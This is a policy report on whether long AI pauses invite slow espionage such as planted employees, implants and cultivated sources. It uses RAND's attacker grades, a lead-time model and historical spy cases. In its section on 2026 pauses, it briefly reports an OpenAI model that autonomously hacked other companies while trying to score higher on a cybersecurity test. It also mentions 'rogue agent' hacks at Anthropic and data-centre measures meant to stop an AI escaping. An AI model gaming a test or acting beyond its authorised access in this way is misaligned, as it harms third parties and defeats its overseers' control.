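# Slow espionage against paused AI developers: planted employees, implants and cultivated sources

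## What a pause protects, from whom, and for how long

An AI pause is a deliberate halt in building or releasing AI models stronger than those that already exist. Companies have halted parts of their work for a few weeks, and researchers have proposed agreements under which countries would stop for decades. A developer that pauses keeps its existing models and the know-how behind them, both of which foreign intelligence services and commercial rivals have good reason to want.

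Some ways of stealing a developer's secrets are slow. An intelligence service can place someone in the company who must work toward access (a planted employee), hide a device or code in equipment or software the company uses (an implant), or gradually win over an existing employee or associate (a cultivated source). An operation that needs a year or more of preparation to yield anything is a long-lead operation, and its lead time is the time from its start to its first useful theft. Whether a years-long pause makes such operations worth mounting depends first on what there is to steal, who has the patience to go after it, and how long pauses last.

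### Weights and insights

Pauses concern frontier models, which *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, defines as models at or above the highest capability of their time. A developer makes one by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. Most of the money spent building a model goes into producing these weights, which are stored in a file that can reach terabytes. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

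A thief who copies the file skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the structure that the numbers fill. In 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the file. The stolen copy also runs without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer puts on its own service.

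Algorithmic insights, by contrast, are worth stealing because they can improve the models a thief trains later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel to the 2024 study, uses the term for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new network design, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick for running a finished model faster. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Rivals who had learned the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but they could have improved every model they went on to train. They would also have needed their own chips, data and engineers, and thieves without those might do better to sell the insight to someone who has them.

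The two kinds of secret leak differently as well. A developer can keep a file of several terabytes on a few guarded servers and watch for anyone trying to move it. An insight may fit into a few sentences, so it can get out through a conversation at a party, a glimpsed screen or the memory of an employee who resigns. The 20 experts RAND consulted in 2025 consistently ranked human sources as the top threat to insights.

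Some insights also lose their advantage within weeks, as others find the same trick or a better one, while others stay valuable for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a secret that takes a spy three years to reach may well be obsolete by then.

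### Five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, money and time that go into one operation. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the defences that should withstand it.

| Grade | People | Budget | Time | Typical attackers | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
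| OC2 | One capable professional | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Several months | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Up to $1 billion | Years | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

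The time column matters most for slow espionage. An OC4 operation has a year from start to finish, so if it takes that long or longer to get an employee into the right team or a doctored component into the right machine, no time is left for the theft. Only OC5 operations have years. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, by RAND's estimate, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. On a strict reading of the scale, then, a long-lead operation against an AI developer has to compete with a major state's other top priorities.

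That reading is probably too strict. RAND combined people, money and time into a single scale for simplicity, but slow espionage can take years without needing many people or much money. One planted employee who works toward access for five years represents five person-years of effort, plus the handlers' work, compared with 100 person-years for a full-sized OC4 operation. An intelligence service with moderate resources could sustain an operation for that long, even though nothing else about it would resemble OC5.

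Later RAND work is consistent with this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address planted operatives as early as the fourth security level, where the main protection is to divide the secrets so that no single insider can reach them all. Their experts also rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every grade, down to OC1. The time limits in the table therefore suit large technical operations, such as a purpose-built implant, better than they suit one employee with a patient handler.

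The grades also reflect little of what a service has prepared beforehand. RAND credits OC5 attackers with access developed over decades, and notes that for states with such assets, each further attack costs much less than developing the capability. An agent who took a job at an AI company two years before anybody thought of pausing gives the operation a two-year head start, so even a short pause may give it enough time. A volunteer, an insider who offers secrets without having been recruited, requires almost no preparation and falls under OC3.

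RAND writes that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority operations. A developer starting from scratch would need years to build an SL5 system. The experts behind the 2024 study agreed fairly well on what weaker attackers can do and much less on OC4 and OC5, so the grades that matter most for slow espionage are also the least certain. A developer can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights if it thought the weights were the likelier target, though spies who failed to steal the weights could then still steal the insights.

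### How long pauses last

A pause can be one-sided, where a rival continues, or agreed, where rivals stop together. The best-known early proposal was for a short, agreed pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories did not stop.

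The pauses that companies made in the summer of 2026 were one-sided and partial. An OpenAI model had autonomously hacked other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no restart date, while staff trained smaller models and tested the safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic,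 a rival developer, had also paused some training.

A company or country that pauses alone can do so only for as long as it is willing to let its lead shrink. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guess that the United States might be able to pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, is less worried about going first. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If he is right, the United States could pause alone for more than six months without losing its lead. Both views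 are untested, because nobody has yet paused for long enough to check them.

Competitive pressure of this kind also motivated "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by late July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In the text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet or specify how long a slowdown should last. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Anthropic, which endorsed the statement along with OpenAI, had gone further in June by calling for a temporary,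 globally coordinated pause or slowdown, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

When proposals for an agreed pause include a timetable, the pause lasts years. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China strike a deal at the end of the 2020s and let AI advance under shared limits until it matches the best human experts. They then hold it at that level from 2035 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with a temporary stop to all new training runs while governments negotiate. The scenario is a recommendation, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

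How long a pause lasts depends on its purpose. OpenAI paused to harden its research environments, a job with a definite end. Kokotajlo wants time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend, and he thinks it is absurd to expect a solution in three months. He expects it to take more than a year and is unsure that a decade would be enough, so the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.

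Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives two reasons in *Introducing Plan A* not to let a pause run forever. The first is that arms control agreements break down. The START treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The second is the team's estimate that a state hiding 1.5 per cent of its chips could build a decisively powerful AI in a little over ten years. He therefore wants the work finished within a decade or two.

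Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, accept a much longer wait. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would last until the world can develop such AI safely, which they think could take decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, somewhat less than some near-frontier models of 2025 required, and restrict research into better algorithms. Developers would produce no stronger weights and, as far as the restrictions worked, no new insights. A public statement of late 2025 also set conditions instead of an end date. Its signatories, more than 50,000 according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, want a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

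| Pause or proposal | Length | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months | Agreed | Proposal; no pause followed |
| Draft international agreement, November 2025 | Possibly decades | Agreed | Proposal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | None | Agreed | Request for the means to slow down |
| *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | Five years (2035 to 2040), longer if necessary | Agreed | Proposal |
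| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Two weeks for models intended for release; no end date for the largest run | One-sided | Actual halt |

The only pauses long enough for a spy to spend years working toward access are agreed ones, and none of them has happened. An agreed pause would give spies more time, but it would also stop rivals from developing anything better than what a thief might take, and it would probably bring foreign inspectors into the data centres. The one-sided halts on record are too short and too recent to show how a patient intelligence service would respond to a long pause, so the evidence on timing has to come from espionage against other targets.

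## The claim that long pauses invite slow operations, and three rival views

One argument holds that only long pauses make slow espionage worthwhile. If a foreign intelligence service needs three years to get an agent within reach of a developer's secrets, it cannot use a six-month pause unless it started long before the pause began. In a five-year pause, it could start from nothing and still have two years to steal secrets.

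Nobody seems to have published the claim in quite this form. The closest is AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), which describes how a top state adversary could run "complex, multi-pronged, and years-long" operations. Its hackers would attack the network while its spymasters recruited agents at every level of the organisation and a logistics team looked for ways to tamper with the hardware. The article is about a possible US government project to build advanced AI and does not discuss pauses.

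### The lead-time condition

Call the lead time of an operation *L*, the length of the pause *H* and the operation's head start *b*, all in months. The operation can pay off during the pause only if

*L* ≤ *H* + *b*

If the lead time is 36 months and the pause lasts 6 months, *b* must be at least 30, so the service must have begun at least 30 months before the pause. If the pause lasts 60 months, *b* can be as low as minus 24, so the service could start in month 24 of the pause and still manage its first useful theft just before the pause ends.

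Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because the operation also has to stay hidden the whole time. If defenders had a one-in-five chance of exposing it each year, a three-year operation would reach its first theft about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). With a one-in-two chance each year, that would fall to one time in eight. A long pause therefore helps slow operations only where defenders are fairly bad at catching them.

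How large *b* can be depends on how much warning the service gets. OpenAI's two-week halt in the summer of 2026 came with almost none. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's policy committed it to pausing once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that it had concluded an unreleased model called Astra did. Even a spymaster who knew about the policy could hardly have known 30 months ahead when a model would cross the threshold.

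Plan A's five-year pause would begin about five years after the deal, so an intelligence service that did nothing until the deal was public could still complete an operation with a ten-year lead time by the end of the pause. About half of that time would come before the pause began.

A one-sided pause is harder to plan around because nobody knows at the start how long it will last. An intelligence service that began a three-year operation when OpenAI halted its largest training run would have been betting that the run would still be on hold in 2029.

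### A target that stands still

According to the claim, a long pause gives a slow operation a stable target as well as more time. A developer at full speed replaces its best model every few months, so an intelligence service planning a three-year operation is aiming at a model that does not exist yet. The company may not yet have built the data centre that will hold the model or hired the people who will guard it. During a long pause, the service would know its target from the start. An implant made for one kind of server would keep working as long as those servers stayed in use, and a source on the right team would stay close to the company's best model.

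*CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes models that already serve customers as "stable, long-lived" versions that stay the same across millions of requests. In a pause, every frontier model would be like that. The paper calls the serving stage high-risk but also the most practical one to protect with software, since a defence built for a fixed target does not need rebuilding every few months.

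An agreed pause could also fix the target's location. Under Plan A, as *Introducing Plan A* explains, the two countries would move almost all their AI chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect, so a foreign service would know which buildings mattered. But the move might undo years of the service's earlier work. An implant could end up in a machine that no longer held anything important, or inspectors could find it while cataloguing the equipment. A planted employee would be more likely to stay in place, since the company would still need staff who understood its systems.

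It is less clear that the people would stay in their jobs. A company with no stronger model to build might reassign an engineer whom an intelligence service had spent two years cultivating, or lose that engineer to another industry. The claim depends on a stable workforce, and no developer has paused long enough to show whether its staff would stay.

A known end date would let an intelligence service plan backwards from it. If a pause ran from the start of 2035 to the start of 2040, a 36-month operation would have to begin by the start of 2037. A service with several operations ready could also delay its theft until the final months, leaving the victim little time to respond before the race resumed. An open-ended pause, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would have no such date. That uncertainty would deter a service only if it thought the pause might end soon. If it expected the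 pause to last decades, it could be fairly confident of finishing a three-year operation in time.

### Operations that are already running

One reply is that the spies are already in place, so the length of a pause makes little difference. Harris and Harris (2025) hold a version of this view in *America's Superintelligence Project*, where they write that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and laboratory researchers, and report a similar assessment from an unnamed former defence official. They advise assuming that the Chinese government already knows all of American laboratories' algorithmic secrets.

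The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen assumes that the AI laboratories are "fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research and code every night. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes him in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Arnold (2025) writes more cautiously in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Chinese services are "very likely" targeting the laboratories. Such attempts may fail, and an agent who gets inside a company may still be years away from its model weights.

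An invented example shows how much a head start changes the comparison between pauses. Suppose a service starts many operations of different kinds on the same day, and defenders catch none of them. Let *F*(*t*) be the share that are ready to steal something useful within *t* years, and suppose *F*(0.5) is 10 per cent, *F*(2.5) is 48 per cent, *F*(5) is 80 per cent and *F*(7) is 90 per cent.

| When the operations began | Ready by the end of a six-month pause | Ready by the end of a five-year pause | Ratio |
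|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day of the pause | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Two years before the pause | 48% | 90% | 1.9 |

The long pause gives the service eight times as many working operations as the short one if the service starts from nothing, but fewer than twice as many if it has a two-year head start.

The ratio overstates the case of those who think the spies are already inside. With the two-year head start, lengthening the pause still raises the share of ready operations from 48 to 90 per cent, a gain of 42 percentage points, compared with 70 points without the head start. The extra length matters little only when the head start is longer still. After five years of preparation, 80 per cent of the operations would be ready before the pause began, so a pause of any length could add at most 20 points.

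When serious operations began matters as much as whether there are any. Aschenbrenner, who also thinks the laboratories are leaking badly, wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped how important advanced AI would be and was not yet making its most extreme efforts. He expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency within a few years. If he was right, the most ambitious operations may be only a year or two old at the end of 2026, and many would still be in preparation if a pause began now.

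The public record does not settle the matter. Harris and Harris report that laboratory insiders told them foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches. An intelligence service that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and its victim might too. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence against the insiders' account, but that account rests on people whom outsiders cannot question.

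### Time for the defender

Others think a long pause would help the people guarding the models more than spies, because good security is also slow to build. Aschenbrenner thinks protecting weights against states probably takes many years, because it needs new hardware, differently designed data centres and repeated rounds of testing. Harris and Harris also measure the lead times for essential infrastructure in years. RAND wrote in 2024 that, if AI advanced quickly, adequate protection would require large investments "starting today". A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives five years of research and development as a possible time to reach SL5, which is as long as the pause in Plan A. A six-month pause would be too short for either a planted employee or a defender starting from scratch.

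An agreed pause would also remove one of the main reasons for putting security off. Aschenbrenner points out that a security measure that slows research by 10 per cent can hurt a laboratory that is racing others, even if the country would be better off if every laboratory adopted it. The same measure does the laboratory much less harm when nobody is training stronger models. A developer that pauses alone gets less of this benefit, because its rivals catch up while it works on security.

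*Introducing Plan A* describes what a defender might hope for. The connections out of the data centres would be so narrow that sending the weights over the network "would take decades", and guards would search people entering and leaving for devices such as USB drives. These measures are meant to stop an AI from escaping, but they would also hinder a thief. They would do much less to protect algorithmic insights.

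If the defences take five years to build and a planted employee needs three to reach the weights, the spy will have access two years before the defences are ready. By the time the new system is finished, the spy may also be one of the people authorised to use it. Time favours the defender only if early improvements block slow operations well before the whole system is complete.

It is also unclear how much protection the finished system would give. Two people argued about this in the comments on the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?* One commenter wanted protection roughly equal to RAND's SL5, by which they meant that even a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years.

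The other, who posts as jbash and says they left "the formal security world", took this to mean one of the top three priorities of the entire Chinese state. jbash thought the only way to get 80 per cent protection against such an effort for two years was not to create the target. The first commenter replied that the phrase meant the year's three highest-priority cyberattacks, which is RAND's OC5. jbash accepted that this was a weaker attacker but still thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in use for two years. By jbash's account, RAND's measures don't address many standard spying techniques, and companies would never accept the isolation and supplier restrictions that RAND includes. In jbash's experience, clients who heard what real assurance required tended to refuse it and put in something much weaker.

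Neither of them offered data, so the exchange shows little beyond how widely informed people disagree. If the risk stayed the same from year to year, the optimistic estimate of an 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years would imply a 57 to 77 per cent chance for five years. The chance of losing the weights would then be 23 to 43 per cent in a five-year pause, compared with about 3 to 5 per cent in a six-month one.

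That increase comes from leaving the same file exposed to attack for ten times as long, so quick attacks alone would produce it. Anyone who thinks that time favours the defender therefore has to show that the yearly risk would fall fast enough during the pause to make up for the extra years.

### Theft that needs no patience

The length of a pause would also matter less if a thief could get what it wanted in weeks. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that nobody needed a "dramatic espionage operation" to learn the laboratories' secrets, since a spy could go to a party in San Francisco or look through the office windows. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart says the frontier laboratories are not protected against states that make them a priority target. A former researcher at one laboratory told Harris and Harris about a flaw that he believed would have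 let any employee copy model weights out undetected. He said managers knew about it and left it unfixed for months, though the account rests on his word.

Copying a model's weights may not take long either. Their size was once a reasonable protection, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression could cut the time needed to move them out over a network from months to days.

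A rival may not even need the model file, because it could use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives about this method. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he reports that the White House said in April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. A paused developer would presumably keep selling access to its existing models, so distillation could continue from the first day of the pause.

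If most routes are this fast, a long pause gives the service much less of an advantage over a short one than it did in the invented example. In that example, only 10 per cent of operations were ready within six months. If 60 per cent had been ready by then, even a pause long enough for every operation to succeed would have given the service only 1.7 times as many successes as a six-month pause.

There are two reasons to doubt that quick theft makes patience pointless. First, the confirmed public cases do not yet include model weights, the most valuable target at a developer that has stopped improving its models. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities, but not its weights. Second, the quick routes are often the easiest to close. Aschenbrenner himself thinks ordinary good practice would help a lot against normal commercial espionage. He gives the example of trading firms that keep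 their edge even though an employee could reveal it in an hour's conversation.

A developer that spent the first year of a pause fixing known flaws, vetting staff and restricting access would first remove the fastest ways to steal from it. Planted employees, implants and cultivated sources would then make up more of the remaining threat. The possibility of quick theft is a good argument against the claim that long pauses invite slow operations when a company's security is weak, but the argument loses force if the company uses the pause to improve its security.

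### A developer that never pauses

A more basic difficulty is that a developer would exist for years whether it paused or not. A service could start a 36-month operation against a company working at full speed, with no end date to constrain it. When the operation matured, the service would steal a model three years more advanced than the one a pause would have frozen. Likewise, an operation that began on the first day of a six-month pause could continue after training resumed and reach its first theft 30 months later, when the target would be more valuable.

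Spies can also penetrate a fast-moving project. The wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, lasted only a few years and moved as fast as its managers could push it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that spies still passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union, which received the plutonium bomb's design from two separate sources. Most of the spies acted out of ideological conviction.

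This leaves a good part of the claim unsupported. The lead-time condition determines which operations can produce results before a pause ends, but it gives no reason to think a spy needs the pause. If a long pause makes slow espionage more attractive, it must change something other than the number of years available.

An intelligence service that has studied a particular data centre, built an implant for its servers and won over someone on the right team loses some of that work whenever the developer changes its equipment or reorganises. A pause might keep the work useful for longer, provided that the pause did not begin with a large reorganisation.

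An agreed pause that really stopped progress might also preserve the value of stolen insights that would soon be obsolete at full speed. A one-sided pause would do less to preserve it, because the thief's own developers would keep advancing. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, so a theft in month 36 would bring the follower nothing new.

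The objection also assumes that, without a pause, AI development would continue much as before for years. Many supporters of long pauses disagree. *Introducing Plan A* discusses the possibility of an uncontrolled leap to superintelligence in the late 2020s or early 2030s, in which the world could go from roughly normal to wholly under the superintelligence's control within a year or two. In that case, an agent who needed three years might be too late, and a pause would give the spy time that would not otherwise exist. It would also give everyone else that time, which is why supporters want a pause.

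The claim survives in a narrower form. A long pause helps slow operations to the extent that it keeps the target recognisable and the stolen material valuable for longer than continued development would. It can also help them by delaying an outcome that would have made the theft irrelevant. It helps them least when only one side pauses, or when the pause begins with moving the machines and replacing the people around them.

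### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer, at least in part:

- How long do real operations take from their start to the first useful theft? If most planted employees and cultivated sources deliver within months, a short pause is nearly as exposed as a long one.
- How many operations against AI developers are already under way, when did they begin, and how close are they to the weights or the most valuable insights? Operations that were ready before a pause began would gain little from its length.
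- How long would a frozen model or an insight remain worth stealing, and how much does that depend on whether the thief's own country has also stopped?
- Would the sites, equipment and staff of a paused developer really stay the same, or would inspectors, new security rules and departures disrupt the spies' preparations?
- Would the yearly risk of theft fall as defenders used the extra time, and would it fall before the slow operations matured?
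- How soon would AI have reached a decisive level without the pause? The shorter that time, the weaker the objection that the developer would have been there to rob anyway.

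## Planted employees: how long it takes to work toward access

Before a planted employee can steal anything, an intelligence service must find and train them, and sometimes build them a false identity. The target must then hire and vet them, and they must get close enough to the secret to take it. In the cases with usable dates, this took from about one to eight years, and some agents never got in.

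Most of those cases come from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study, done for the US Defense Department, of 209 Americans who spied against their own country or tried to.

### From recruitment to first access

Ana Montes gained access fastest. According to a US indictment, Cuban intelligence found her in 1984 through Marta Rita Velazquez, a fellow student at a graduate school of international affairs. In March 1985 the two women travelled to Cuba on false passports, via Madrid and Prague. Cuban officers taught them to use coded radio messages and gave them practice lie-detector tests. That September, Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. She became its top official on Cuba and, by Herbig's count, reported to Havana for 17 years. She had applied under her own name with a genuine degree, so the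 Cubans did not need to build a cover story.

Velazquez herself took longer to gain access. Prosecutors allege that Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1983, that she began a series of government legal jobs in 1989, and that she sent Havana Top Secret information during the 1990s. She moved to Sweden in 2002 and has never stood trial.

Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn began working for Cuba in 1978. Their recruiter told Kendall to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets, for example at the CIA or the State Department. He got one in 1985, when he moved from contract teaching to a State Department post as an analyst on Europe, and he kept his access for more than 20 years.

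Glenn Duffie Shriver sought a government job with access to secrets but never saw a classified document. In October 2004, soon after leaving university, he answered an advertisement in China for people to write political papers. The Chinese intelligence officers behind it told him plainly that they wanted secrets, and he agreed to look for a job that would give him some. He failed the State Department's entrance examination in 2005 and 2006, then applied to the CIA in 2007. The CIA didn't bring him in for final interviews until 2010. The FBI arrested him that June, nearly six years after he answered the advertisement.

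Agents from abroad first have to establish themselves in the country. Karl Koecher, who worked for Czechoslovak intelligence, arrived in the United States in 1965 posing as a refugee from communism and became a CIA translator in 1973. Sergey Cherkasov, whom the Dutch and US governments describe as a Russian military intelligence officer, lived for about a decade as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira. He earned a master's degree in Washington and got an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, but the Dutch authorities turned him back when he landed in April 2022. A Brazilian court convicted him of using false documents. Russia says he is a wanted drug trafficker.

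| Person | Working for | Start | First access | Years to access | Exposure | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Koecher | Czechoslovakia | 1965 | 1973 | 8 | Arrest, 1984 | No agreed public account |
| Kendall Myers | Cuba | 1978 | 1985 | 7 | Arrest, 2009 | FBI search for a spy in the State Department, then an undercover agent posing as a Cuban |
| Marta Rita Velazquez (alleged) | Cuba | 1983 | 1989 | 6 | Indictment, 2004 | Montes, questioned after her own arrest |
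| Ana Montes | Cuba | 1984 | 1985 | 1 | Arrest, 2001 | A DIA investigator who linked her to an unidentified Cuban agent |
| Glenn Duffie Shriver | China | 2004 | Never | – | Arrest, 2010 | False statements during CIA screening |
| Sergey Cherkasov (alleged) | Russia | Early 2010s | Never | – | Refused entry, 2022 | Dutch intelligence |

The table omits Chi Mak, an engineer at a Californian defence contractor, because nobody can date his operation with confidence. A jury convicted him in 2007 of conspiring to export restricted naval technology to China and of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent. US officials alleged that China had sent him to the United States decades earlier to work his way into the defence industry. He denied being a spy, and the jury did not have to decide why he had come.

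None of the four who got in took three years, the lead time assumed in most of the examples so far. Only Montes could have started on the first day of a five-year pause and had access before it ended. Velazquez would have needed a head start of about one year, Myers two and Koecher three. For a six-month pause, those three would have needed head starts of five and a half to seven and a half years, and Montes about six months. These figures are rough, because most of the dates are given only to the year and first access may come well before the first useful theft. They suggest that even a five-year pause is rather short for this kind of operation, unless governments announce it years ahead, as they would under Plan A.

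The targets in the table were mostly government agencies, however, and most of the delay came before the job began. Shriver spent five years on applications. Myers and Montes got access with their jobs, since an intelligence analyst can do very little without a clearance. An AI company can hire an engineer in weeks or months and then decide, year by year, what that engineer may see, so a planted employee would do most of the waiting inside the company. That gives colleagues and security staff longer to notice something odd, but it also gives the spy time to learn who has access to what.

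Waiting can cost little. The Chinese officers paid Shriver $70,000 in all, 7 percent of the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for an operation by a crime syndicate or an industrial spy. An intelligence service could support a dozen people like him for years and lose little if most of them failed.

### Remote workers under false names

North Korea has shown how quickly an outsider can get onto a company's payroll. Its government sends thousands of IT workers to find remote jobs with foreign companies under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money for the state. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains other firms' staff in computer security, disclosed that it had hired one of them as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant sat through four video interviews, and passed a background check because the identity belonged to a real American. The new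 employee's laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security staff noticed the same day and said the company had lost no data.

The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean workers at other companies had copied their employers' code to their own accounts and, once discovered, held it to ransom. Such an operation can take a few months or less from application to theft, so it could begin after a six-month pause started and finish before the pause ended.

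AI developers face applicants of this kind too. Before its share listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had been, and expected to be again, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, quotes the passage and adds that Anthropic also warned of rivals and state-backed groups pressuring staff after they join. In the quoted sentence, Anthropic does not name a country or say whether any of these applicants got a job. Some may have wanted only the salary. Still, a leading developer has reported these attempts in a document for which it is legally answerable.

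RAND calls planting an employee "candidate placement". It listed an attack method only if it had evidence of a real case, if several experts vouched for cases that were not public, or if most of those who commented thought a newer method likely to work. The idea therefore has some backing beyond speculation. But only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats, so the interviews are a weak basis for judging how long a planted employee would need to gain access.

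Some secrets take a planted employee longer to reach than others. A newly hired engineer may see a lot of code and hear colleagues discuss what works. RAND points out that far more people need to know a model's architecture than need to copy its weights, because researchers improving the model and engineers making it cheaper to run both have to understand its design. Most staff who use the weights can do so through an interface that prevents copying. A worker under a false name might therefore learn something useful within months but never gain access to the weights.

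A borrowed identity is also hard to keep up for long. The remote worker has to avoid coming to the office, and any closer check on the name may end the job. Montes and Myers didn't have this problem because they lied only about their loyalty when they applied. An intelligence service willing to wait years for an employee to earn a company's trust would do better with someone like them.

### How many spies took the job in order to spy

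Extra time for planting employees matters less if planted employees are rare. Herbig's study is the largest public source on how common they are, although its categories do not quite fit the question. It covers Americans whose spying began between 1947 and 2015, including some who were never convicted because they had defected, died or received immunity. Researchers recorded the details of each case from press reports, biographies and court papers, using a common set of definitions. The study excludes foreigners such as Cherkasov and anyone the authorities have not caught or publicly identified.

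The study's three periods add up to 120 spies who volunteered, 87 who were recruited and two unknown cases. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. Most planted employees would be among the recruits, but so would people who had held their jobs for years before anyone approached them.

Lacking a security clearance at the start is also a poor guide to who had to work toward access. Of the 62 people who began without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who already had access, and another 16 passed on unclassified information. The 62 don't include Kendall Myers, who, on Cuban instructions, spent seven years getting a cleared job.

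In Project Slammer, US government psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed people convicted of espionage. Fischer's article *Espionage*, written in the early 1990s for the Defense Department's security training institute, reports that none of the 30 people interviewed by then had entered a position of trust intending to spy.

However, the sample could hardly have included most of the people in the table above. Koecher had gone home in a prisoner exchange in 1986. Myers and Montes were still working for the US government, and so was Velazquez, if the indictment is right. Successful planted employees are the least likely to be in prison and available for an interview there. The interviewees also had to be willing to talk, and they had an obvious reason to say that they had started out honest.

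Herbig's case histories include at least four people who sought government jobs after committing to a foreign intelligence service: Montes, Myers, Shriver and, allegedly, Velazquez. They make up about 2 per cent of the 209 people in the study. The true share must be higher, because the study describes only some cases in detail, but a great many more would have to be hidden for planting to be the usual method.

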